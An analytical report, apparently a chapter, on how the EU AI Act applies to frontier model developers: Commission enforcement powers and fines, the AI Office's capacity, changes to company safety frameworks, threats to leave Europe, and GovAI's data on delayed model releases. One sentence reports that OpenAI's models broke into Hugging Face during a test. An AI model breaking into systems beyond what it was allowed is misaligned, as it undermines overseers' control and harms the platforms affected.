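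Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can then tell a developer to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation. It can also demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Such a settlement could change a model worldwide if the developer decided a separate European version was not worth the cost.

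The EU can also take the more drastic step of ordering the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Such an order directly affects only the model's availability in the EU, but the threat of one may persuade a company with large European sales to change the model instead.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must hear the developer's side and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

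Basing the limit on fines on the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. Given Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, which is less than 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The limit in 2027 would be at least $489 million, because it would be based on 2026 revenue.

### When the rules apply

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines took effect. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

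An updated version of an older model could also have until 2027 to comply, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. The Commission does not expect companies to retrain older models if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the gap. For models released before the rules began, the copyright duty may therefore lead developers to change only their documentation.

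The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as 高 reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026). It did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 labels the passages that the amendments changed, and none of them are in the articles on the 10²⁵ threshold, notification, basic duties, demands for measures or fines.

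### Whether the AI Office can use these powers

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff as enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit is only part of the AI Office, but it has to deal with several of the world's richest technology companies, each of which may release multiple models a year.

Critics already complain that the Office is too slow or too small. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post". By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was describing wider criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

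The Commission says it has built the structures and skills it needs, and it held talks with developers for a year before its powers began. The AI Act requires companies to run the tests, pay for them and explain the results, so a small team can review a company's evidence without repeating every experiment. The AI Office can also bring in outside experts, and it can learn about problems from whistleblowers and, through a separate complaints channel, from companies that build on a model (European Commission, 2026).

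Outside evaluators and companies that build on a model can provide only limited help. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 guidelines that evaluators' results might be inconsistent because there were still few evaluators and their methods were new. A company that builds on a model may notice missing documentation, but it is unlikely to know whether the developer protects the model's weights properly or overlooked a dangerous capability in testing.

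A small staff can probably find out whether a developer has filed a report, and the Commission has a simple case against a developer that refuses to answer questions. It is much harder to show that a developer's tests were poor or its safeguards too weak. The Commission can demand specific measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so a shortage of evaluators limits its ability to change how models are developed much more than its ability to obtain documents.

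## Whether developers changed their practices because of the EU rules

Several developers that signed the Code of Practice have rewritten or added to their safety policies since the EU's duties began in August 2025. It is harder to show that the EU caused the changes, because the same companies had already made many of the commitments in the Code, and California's governor signed a similar law, SB 53, in September 2025.

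### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an "over-reach" (Shah, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Meta refused to sign any of them.

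No major Chinese developer is on the list. Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by August 2026, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). They have European customers, including Siemens, which has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. But a company that gives its weights away may earn too little in Europe to care about easier relations with the AI Office. Huxiu adds that signing might lead Beijing to restrict the export of a company's most advanced weights.

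The prospect of gentler enforcement gave companies a reason to sign the EU code of practice, but the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The refusals by Meta and xAI are evidence against that accusation, though the underlying law binds both companies anyway. A signature alone is weak evidence that a company changed its conduct.

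### Safety frameworks before and after August 2025

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had a safety framework, or written policy for managing dangerous capabilities, before the EU's duties began.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework in August 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 (February 2025) |
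| New documents | Separate Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Separate Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) of the same framework |
| Legal reason given | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | SB 53 and the EU Code | None in the list of changes for 3.1 |
| Harmful manipulation | In the compliance framework | Dropped in April 2025, back in May 2026 | Added in version 3.0 |

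OpenAI is the most explicit about its reasons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires, and also serves as the company's framework under California's law. The document commits OpenAI to deciding every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating, and to correcting any failure to follow the Code. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is legally the provider of its models in the EU, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk there.

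These are changes to documents and internal oversight, and the company may not have had to change much else. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it said the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Some of the new text also draws more on California law than on the EU rules. OpenAI uses the EU's term "systemic risk", but its definition refers to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, the thresholds in California's SB 53.

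All three companies now cover harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run an influence campaign during an election, and this is a better sign of EU influence. The Code requires companies to examine this risk, but none of the American state bills does, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's law therefore cannot explain why the companies cover it.

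OpenAI's case is especially informative because the company reversed an earlier decision. Feedbagel's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* notes that OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, most likely because of the Code, it restored the category in a document written for regulators. But the practical effect may be small, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has set no risk levels for it and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

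Anthropic also separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. According to Anthropic, the compliance framework covers manipulation, while the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated AI research. This separation makes it easier to see what the law added, though Anthropic does not say which law required each part.

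Google went further than OpenAI on manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a capability level at which a model could be dangerously manipulative, and Google says it checks new frontier models against such levels before their first general release. If Google would not have run those tests without the EU rules, the rules changed how it develops models. Version 3.0, which introduced the manipulation category, came out seven weeks after the EU's duties began. But Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced that version for Google, credited the company's collaboration with outside experts.

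Google's documents contain other traces of the Act. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google promised to review each year how well the framework suited "the management of systemic risk" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Version 3.1 keeps the review but replaces the EU's term with "significant and severe risk". It also treats all versions built from one main training run as the same model, as the Commission does.

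Google's most substantial change is to security. Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework raises the recommended protection for models with dangerous capabilities to cover insiders and well-resourced attackers other than governments, which is close to the Code's standard. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, the new level involves background checks, simulated attacks, teams that look for insider threats, and a response team on duty around the clock. These measures would also protect people far outside Europe.

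It is unclear how much of this was new in practice. Google may already have had some of these protections, and the GovAI researcher notes that AI companies were becoming more worried about insiders in any case. Google DeepMind can also accept a lower level of security if it judges the protection adequate.

### Outside testing and model reports

If the Code pushed companies to do more than they wanted, the effect should be easiest to see in independent testing. The Code requires such testing unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. CSIS reports that the industry objected to this requirement as going beyond the AI Act, and that lawmakers in California and New York removed similar provisions from their bills.

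The published frameworks show little change. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, and Google says it will involve them "as needed". Neither company commits to an independent test of every new frontier model. Anthropic has used outside testers, including the British and American government institutes and the evaluation organisation METR, but it lists this work under its voluntary commitments.

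The companies may have promised the AI Office more than they have published. OpenAI's public framework is a summary, and the full version may contain stricter rules on outside testing. Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can check.

Model reports present a similar problem. OpenAI published "system cards", documents describing a model's risks and test results, long before the Code existed, and still does. In the new reports, the company must also set out what might undermine its judgment that a model's risks are acceptable. Writing this down could expose a weak argument before release, or staff could just be putting an existing decision into the format the regulator wants.

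### Agreement or leverage

The Code drew on leading companies' existing practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, it said that the required frameworks "build upon" its own policy. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's safety measures with companies' published frameworks, and CSIS describes the overlap as substantial.

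A company that complies with such a code may already agree with it. Its compliance would still be useful to the EU, since it would take little effort and would last, but it would not result from leverage. Companies also sign pledges that are not a condition of market access. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms for their models under a voluntary declaration launched by the French president (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). A French safety group complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

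CSIS makes the broadest case that agreement explains the pattern. It compared nine sets of rules and proposals: six American state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Four requirements recurred: developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. The state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while heavier proposals, such as a compulsory shutdown capability, failed.

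CSIS calls this "coevolution" and doubts that the Brussels Effect explains it. A 2023 US executive order had already set a computing threshold for the most powerful models, which influenced both the state bills and the EU negotiators. Many of the same people worked on several of these texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported a California bill and then led the work on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code.

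This history shows that the EU did not invent the common measures, but its rules may still have had an effect, because a company may ignore a voluntary promise until a law penalizes breaking it. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, although twenty had signed the Seoul commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. If a company had promised good security in 2024 but paid for it only once the EU could impose fines, the EU's leverage would explain the spending, even if the rule's wording reflected what companies had already agreed to.

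CSIS also has a reason to play down European influence, because its report urges the US government to build on the state laws and explicitly tells it not to see them as imports from the EU. The evidence about dates and people is still good, but it concerns how lawmakers wrote the rules and doesn't show what companies would have done without them.

Several kinds of evidence could help to separate agreement from leverage:

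- A developer takes a costly step that the Code requires but that it had not promised before and that no American law demands. The new work on manipulation partly fits this description, though its cost is unknown.
- A developer skips a test or safeguard for a model that it does not offer in Europe. This would suggest that it runs the test elsewhere only because of the EU.
- Internal budgets, emails or testimony show that a company hired security staff or delayed a release because of the Act.
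- The AI Office objects to a model report, and the company then changes the model.
- The EU weakens a duty and companies stop doing what it required.

The Commission is best placed to collect much of this evidence, because it can compare successive versions of the documents that companies send it. But it gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so companies made their first-year changes before it could fine them. The companies may have been preparing for enforcement or doing what they wanted to do anyway.

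In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the company to do this. A developer willing to give up sales for safety might well follow much of the Code without being told to, but a less cautious one might not.

### Companies that cite the Act

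In its July 2026 analysis, the Thomson Reuters Foundation looked for the Act's influence across a much wider group of 2,973 companies. Of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that the Foundation sees this as evidence of a Brussels Effect, though not yet a broad one.

The group behind that figure is small. Only 13% of the companies had any formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, mentioned the Act. About 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, which is roughly 3% of the whole sample. American firms make up 35% of that non-EU group, or about 34 companies.

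Hajdari describes the non-EU firms as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the Act also applies to foreign companies that offer AI systems in Europe. A Swiss bank or an American software company with European customers may cite the Act because it has to comply there. A citation does not show that the company also applies the EU's requirements to customers elsewhere.

The figures are even weaker evidence about frontier training. Most companies in such a sample use or resell AI rather than train large models, so the parts of the Act that matter to them concern uses such as hiring and credit. A bank could have an excellent policy based on the AI Act without affecting how OpenAI trains the model that the bank uses. Mentioning a law is also much easier than changing a product. Thomson Reuters reports, from the same data project, that 72% of companies carry out no assessment of AI's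 impact.

### Whether the EU's requirements will spread

Christoph (2026) describes a more promising route for European influence in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*. A developer has to produce test results, documentation and incident reports for the AI Office. If regulators in Japan or Canada accept the same material, the company can save money by reusing it, and the EU's requirements spread even if no other country copies the law. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI, because those that want to build their own may prefer a domestic system.

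OpenAI uses the model reports it prepares for the EU as the transparency reports that California requires. However, one of its promises to update these reports applies only to models covered by the EU AI Act.

Christoph's argument depends on work that was unfinished when he wrote in February 2026. Evaluators had no agreed methods that would let a regulator in one country rely on a test done for another. Technical standards were still in preparation. The EU had not fully defined a serious incident, and no system existed for using incident reports to improve later tests. Christoph wanted the AI Office to set a common format for test results that would state which version of the model the evaluators tested and how much access they had. Without a common format, he warned, companies might prepare a different package for each country.

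If he is right, the EU will mainly influence how companies record and explain their tests. This could improve the tests themselves, since a company that must disclose how long testers worked and what access they had may be embarrassed by a weak effort. But a regulator that accepts the EU's format can still set a lower safety standard.

The sceptics point out that few governments have copied the Act. Writing for CEPA, Anda Bologa named Peru as a country that had followed the EU's approach, though analysts doubted that Peru could enforce its laws. Canada and Brazil had drafted similar legislation but not completed it. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had all chosen lighter approaches. Bologa gives several reasons: the Act is complicated, the EU moved before countries had agreed on an approach in international talks, and companies face high costs before they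 can release a product.

This is good evidence against a strong de jure Brussels Effect so far, but only indirect evidence of what developers do. Bologa's comparison concerns the AI Act as a whole, especially its rules for high-risk uses, and she accepts that large technology companies could still build one product to EU specifications. Partial imitation of the Act by other countries may add little pressure on developers. South Korea used the EU's language about risk and transparency in its AI law but set a maximum fine of about €21,000, which gives a frontier developer almost no financial reason to change a model.

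## Threats to leave the EU and the record of delayed and withheld models

A developer that dislikes European rules can also leave or stay out of the EU market, or threaten to. In the best-known cases, the company threatened to leave but stayed. Developers have more often held back a single model, either for a few weeks or permanently, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has counted these cases.

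### Sam Altman's threat in 2023

On 24 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company might leave the EU because of it. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*. He added that OpenAI would try to comply, but there were "technical limits to what's possible".

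Altman objected mainly to the draft's "high risk" category, which might have covered large models such as GPT-4 and required their developers to meet additional safety requirements. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system was not inherently high-risk.

European politicians reacted angrily. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, accused Altman of attempting "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Altman had also said he had heard that the draft was "going to get pulled back" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023), but Dragos Tudorache, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the text, told Reuters that he did not see "any dilution happening anytime soon" (Daily Sabah). On 26 May, two days after the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave (Mukherjee and Coulter, *ChatGPT-maker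 OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*, Reuters).

OpenAI got the change it wanted. The draft that European legislators later approved did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave makers of powerful "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* describes this as a success for the company.

The threat probably had little to do with the new wording. Quiet lobbying is a better explanation than two days of public confrontation. OpenAI had argued against the high-risk label in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, eight months before Altman spoke in London. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes that campaign from internal documents. Members of the Parliament had also agreed on their draft in May, before the threat.

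The threat's credibility is hard to judge because Altman discussed whether OpenAI could comply but not what compliance would cost compared with leaving. Any company that cannot meet a rule has to leave or break the law, so saying that OpenAI would leave if it could not comply was close to a truism. The pressure came from his hint that compliance might be impossible.

There were already reasons to doubt that OpenAI would leave the EU. It had just added privacy measures to get ChatGPT back online in Italy, so it was willing to adapt its product for a single European country. It also withdrew the threat before anyone had changed the draft Act in response, and it has stayed even though the final Act still puts duties on its models.

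### Meta's data transfers and Apple's assistant

Meta's best-known warning concerned privacy law. In 2020, the EU's top court struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States. Meta wrote in its February 2022 annual report that without a new arrangement or another legal basis for the transfers, it would "likely be unable to offer" Facebook and Instagram in Europe, a passage quoted by Deseret News. *Meta threatens to pull the plug on Facebook and Instagram in Europe* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) and much of the press treated this as a threat. But listed companies also use annual reports to warn investors about serious risks, so Meta may have written the passage partly for legal reasons.

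In May 2023, the Irish privacy regulator issued the order Meta had feared, giving the company less than five months to stop transferring data to the United States and fining it a record $1.3 billion (Meyer, 2023, *As Meta is hit with EU data ban and $1.3 billion fine*). Seven weeks later, the EU approved a new data agreement with the United States, which resolved the problem at least temporarily. *Meta won't have to pull Facebook and Instagram out of Europe* (Meyer, 2023) called it a "last-minute reprieve".

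Nobody found out whether Meta would have left, but an exit looks unlikely. Keeping Europeans' data in Europe, its other lawful option, might have been very expensive for a global social network, but leaving would have cost it everything it earned there from two of its largest products. Meta also can't take much credit for the agreement, because many other companies that send data across the Atlantic needed it too.

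Apple's dispute with the EU in 2026 concerned a single product, which is much easier to give up. In June, Apple said that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU when it launched elsewhere later that year. The company blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. As Chan (2026) reported in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Apple complained that it would have to let competing assistants reach users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to introduce Siri AI gradually over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that the DMA did not stop Apple from launching new products, and that the company had simply asked for an 18-month exemption.

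Apple's threat was credible, at least by its own account of what it stood to lose. It would keep selling iPhones in Europe without the new assistant, so withholding it would cost the company little in the short run, while compliance meant opening a central feature of the phone to competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* also promised Europeans the assistant on Macs and Vision headsets. If it was ready for those devices, neither translation nor a lack of computing power can explain its absence from the phone.

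Critics suspected Apple of deliberately delaying new AI features in Europe to put pressure on the EU, according to *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026). This was the second such delay, and Apple gave no release date this time, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026). The first delay ended in spring 2025, when Apple brought its earlier AI features to Europe in a software update.

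### How often developers delayed or withheld models

Disputes like these attract attention because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often Europeans go without a new model. The best measurement is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (June 2026), which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

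| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* gives the EU figure as "at least" 11%, which is sensibly cautious because public sources can easily miss a short delay. Roughly nine in ten releases still reached the EU at the same time as the United States, as one would expect from the earlier arithmetic for companies with large European sales.

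The dataset contains 68 cases of delay or non-release. This figure seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 models is about 41 and 7% is about 26, for a total of 67. A model delayed or withheld in both places would then be counted twice, so fewer than 68 of the 375 models may have been affected.

The 71-day delay affected Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. It was then the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Europeans had to wait for the web app, but European programmers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day. A likely reason is that a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public is responsible for the personal data people type into it, whereas businesses that build on the programming interface take on much of that responsibility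 themselves.

Delays to the most capable models have been rare and partial. The UK never had to wait for the leading model, and the EU waited only once, for one way of using it. European businesses were already using that model, so it did not have to be changed for Europe.

Delays also became less common over time. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had turned from research groups into commercial businesses, with proper legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how privacy law applied to chatbots. GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026.

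They did find several models that developers offered only to selected organisations, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber. Such restricted releases do not show up as delays to a public model, but they may matter more to a European government or bank than a late chatbot does. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its widely available Fable model. The restrictions on Fable 5 had ended by July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model only in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

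### Data protection law and the AI Act

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The remaining three fall into neither group.

Privacy law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where it affected training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had delayed a release.

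The comparison with the UK strengthens the finding about privacy law. The UK kept much the same data protection law after it left the EU, but it had fewer delays. If companies were late in the EU mainly because they cared little about the market, the UK should have waited longer, because its market is much smaller. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators, who enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. *AI at risk in the EU* (2025) similarly argues that the problem is how the EU implements its privacy law, not regulation as such. The UK may also have had fewer delays because models built for Americans need no translation there.

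If GovAI is right, a government can lose early access to models because of how it applies a law as well as what the law requires. Companies were ready to launch in a country with similar rules but clearer guidance.

The finding that the AI Act did not delay releases is much weaker than it sounds, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten of the 96 months in the study, and enforcement began after the study ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement might create new barriers. Companies already had the Act's duties in early 2026, so the lack of delays then is mildly reassuring, but no company risked a fine for ignoring them.

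The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, a month before the first release in the dataset, so the data include no earlier period for comparison.

GovAI calls its judgments about causes tentative and says that regulation was not necessarily the only cause even where it was the main one. Companies do not usually publish the internal advice behind a delay, and their public explanations may be self-serving, since blaming regulators is more flattering than admitting that a product was unfinished or that another market came first. When Meta withheld a model, for example, it cited the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement quoted by CEPA. That may well have been true, but Meta was also campaigning for looser rules at the time.

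The study also gives minor models the same weight as major ones and covers only four American companies. It excludes most of the products that have caused complaints in Europe. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in late 2024, for example, it left out the EU and the UK. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram reached the EU 18 months after the United States, according to *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025). The share of AI products that come late to Europe could therefore be well above 11%, though nobody seems to have counted products the way the study counted models.

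GovAI's figures measure EU delays against US releases, so they would show no delay if a developer held a model back everywhere until it met European law, even though EU rules had affected customers worldwide. Fewer delays could mean that companies had started planning for European law earlier in development, which would be a sign of greater leverage, or that regulators had become easier to satisfy. The figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they record when a model arrived, not whether the company had changed it.

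### What a delay shows

The simplest explanation for a delay is that compliance takes time. Lawyers have to work out what the rules require, engineers may have to build a consent screen or a deletion tool, and the regulator may have questions. Waiting can be the cheapest choice. If the hypothetical developer held back its feature, worth $40 million a year, for 71 days, it would lose about $7.8 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or $400 million for this company, so waiting pays off if it lowers the chance of the maximum fine by about two percentage points.

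Holding back the company's whole European business for 71 days would cost about $195 million, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the maximum fine by nearly 49 percentage points. Companies therefore have good reason to delay a product over a fairly small legal doubt without ever seriously considering leaving the EU.

A company can also delay a release as a bargaining move, giving up some revenue for a while in the hope that disappointed customers will complain to their government. Bill Echikson, a fellow at the Digital Innovation Initiative, attributed most of the delays to uncertainty about fines, but thought companies might also be "making a political point about overregulation" (quoted in Burke (2025), *Innovation Gap*). The tactic works best with a well-known product that earns the company little directly, such as a new feature on a phone customers already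 own.

Apple's behaviour in 2026 fits that description. It blamed a specific law in a press release on the day it presented the product, and gave no date for a European launch. But a company with a real compliance problem would also want its customers to know who was to blame. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what Apple proposed to the Commission. It would be more revealing if a company released a product unchanged soon after winning a concession on an unrelated rule.

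Companies sometimes launch later in Europe for reasons other than regulation. A company that is short of chips may serve its home market first, and one that has tested a product only in English may delay releasing it in other languages. Jackson reports that by April 2025 Google was offering its AI-written search summaries in only eight of the EU's 27 member states. EU law is the same in all 27, so it cannot fully explain the difference, although some national regulators enforce privacy law more strictly than others.

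Low priority and regulation can also combine to delay a release. A legal problem that a company would solve within a week for its most profitable product might take months for one that earns little, because the company has less reason to pay for the legal work. GovAI could reasonably attribute that delay to regulation, but it would have been shorter in a larger market under the same law. This may partly explain why Meta, which gave its Llama models away, has the highest rate of the four companies.

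Consumer and privacy groups argue that a delay is not necessarily a loss. Sébastien Pant of BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, said that if companies cannot guarantee that their products respect the law, "consumers are not missing out". He considers such products not yet safe to sell in the EU and believes companies are responsible for fixing them before launch. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, said people do not expect companies to train AI on their public posts.

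Their argument is strongest when a company changes something before launch or because a regulator intervenes. The social network X, for example, agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model after the Irish regulator took it to court, which was a more substantial change than a late launch or a new privacy notice. The argument is weaker if a company spends months waiting for a regulator to clarify the law and then releases the same product with the same safeguards, because Europeans have waited without gaining any protection. John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute that governments should take such delays into account when they design and apply AI rules.

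Withholding a product does not always keep Europeans from using it either. Burke describes guides that showed them how to reach Sora through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Those who followed the guides used the version OpenAI built for other markets, without any changes that European law might have required.

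## Meta's withheld models and its refusal to sign the Code of Practice

Meta delayed or withheld about a quarter of its language models in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies that GovAI studied. The best-known cases are the multimodal versions of Llama, which handle images as well as text. Meta gave Llama away as open weights, so withholding it cost the company little direct revenue. But European programmers could not build on a model that their competitors elsewhere could download for free.

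### The dispute over users' posts

In May 2024, Meta announced that it would train future models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. It planned to start in June and sent users in the EU more than 2 billion notifications with a way to opt out. Meta says it had briefed European regulators months earlier and addressed the little feedback they gave. But in June, regulators had it pause training on EU data, and a couple of weeks later privacy authorities from across the region sent it dozens of questions.

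In July 2024, Meta said it would release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, but would withhold it and later multimodal models from the EU. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) traced the decision to the GDPR, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to offer a larger text-only Llama to European customers. It also planned to release the multimodal model in the UK, whose privacy law is nearly identical to the GDPR, and complained that EU regulators took much longer than others to interpret existing law. According to The Decoder, Meta also kept its AI assistant out of the EU for the time being.

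The dispute over training data does not fully explain why Meta withheld its models from Europe. If regulators objected to training on Europeans' posts, Meta could have trained a model without those posts and released it there. Meta said it needed European data so that its products would reflect the region's terminology and culture, but a programmer in Lisbon would probably still have preferred a model trained without that data to no model.

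Images may have been the harder problem. Holiday photos that an American posts publicly can show Europeans who never consented, and Meta could not easily find and remove all such photos. This would explain why text-only models reached the EU while models that handle images did not.

### What the licence forbade

Meta carried out the decision through the licence. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its usage policy denied individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there the right to use the multimodal models. Durner recorded in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face also blocked downloads from the EU. The two small text-only models in the same release stayed available.

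Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) repeats the exclusion. It had a wider effect this time because both models Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, were multimodal, so Europeans had no text-only version to use instead.

The exclusion still left many people in Europe able to use the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how the company reads its own clause:

| Person or company | May they use the multimodal models? |
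|---|---|
| A company with its main place of business in the EU | No |
| An EU resident working on a personal project | No |
| An EU resident employed directly by a non-EU company | Yes, for that job |
| A non-EU company with programmers in an EU office | Yes |
| A non-EU subsidiary of an EU company | Yes, if no EU affiliate helps to develop or distribute the product |
| A non-EU company selling a product in the EU | Yes |
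| An EU customer using that product | Yes |

Under Llama 4's licence, a start-up in Lyon could not build a photo-search app on the model, but a Californian company could build one, even using programmers employed in Lyon, and sell it there. In July 2024, Axios had thought Meta's decision might also stop foreign companies from selling such products in Europe, but the licence allowed it.

The clause therefore did little for Europeans' privacy. It did not remove anyone's data from the model, and European customers could still use the model through foreign products. But it reduced Meta's direct dealings with Europe, since the company could say it had not licensed the model to anyone based there. If a European copied the weights from somewhere else, Meta could claim a breach of the licence, though it had no technical way to disable the copy.

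### Who is responsible for an excluded model

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, exclusion clauses may also determine which company has to meet the AI Act's duties. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a company that builds another developer's model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded such use.

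Suppose a Canadian company builds Llama 4 into an app and sells it in Spain. If Meta had ruled out every use of the model in the EU, the Canadian company would become the provider. It would need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, although it neither trained the model nor saw the data. A complete exclusion can move the duties from the company best able to meet them to one that may not be able to. The Canadian company's safest response would be to use another model.

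Meta's clause probably does not have that effect, because Meta expressly allows foreign companies to sell products containing the model in the EU. The clause excludes European developers, but the test in the guidelines is whether Meta has excluded the European market. On the Commission's reading, Meta would most likely remain the provider in the Canadian example, though a court could disagree.

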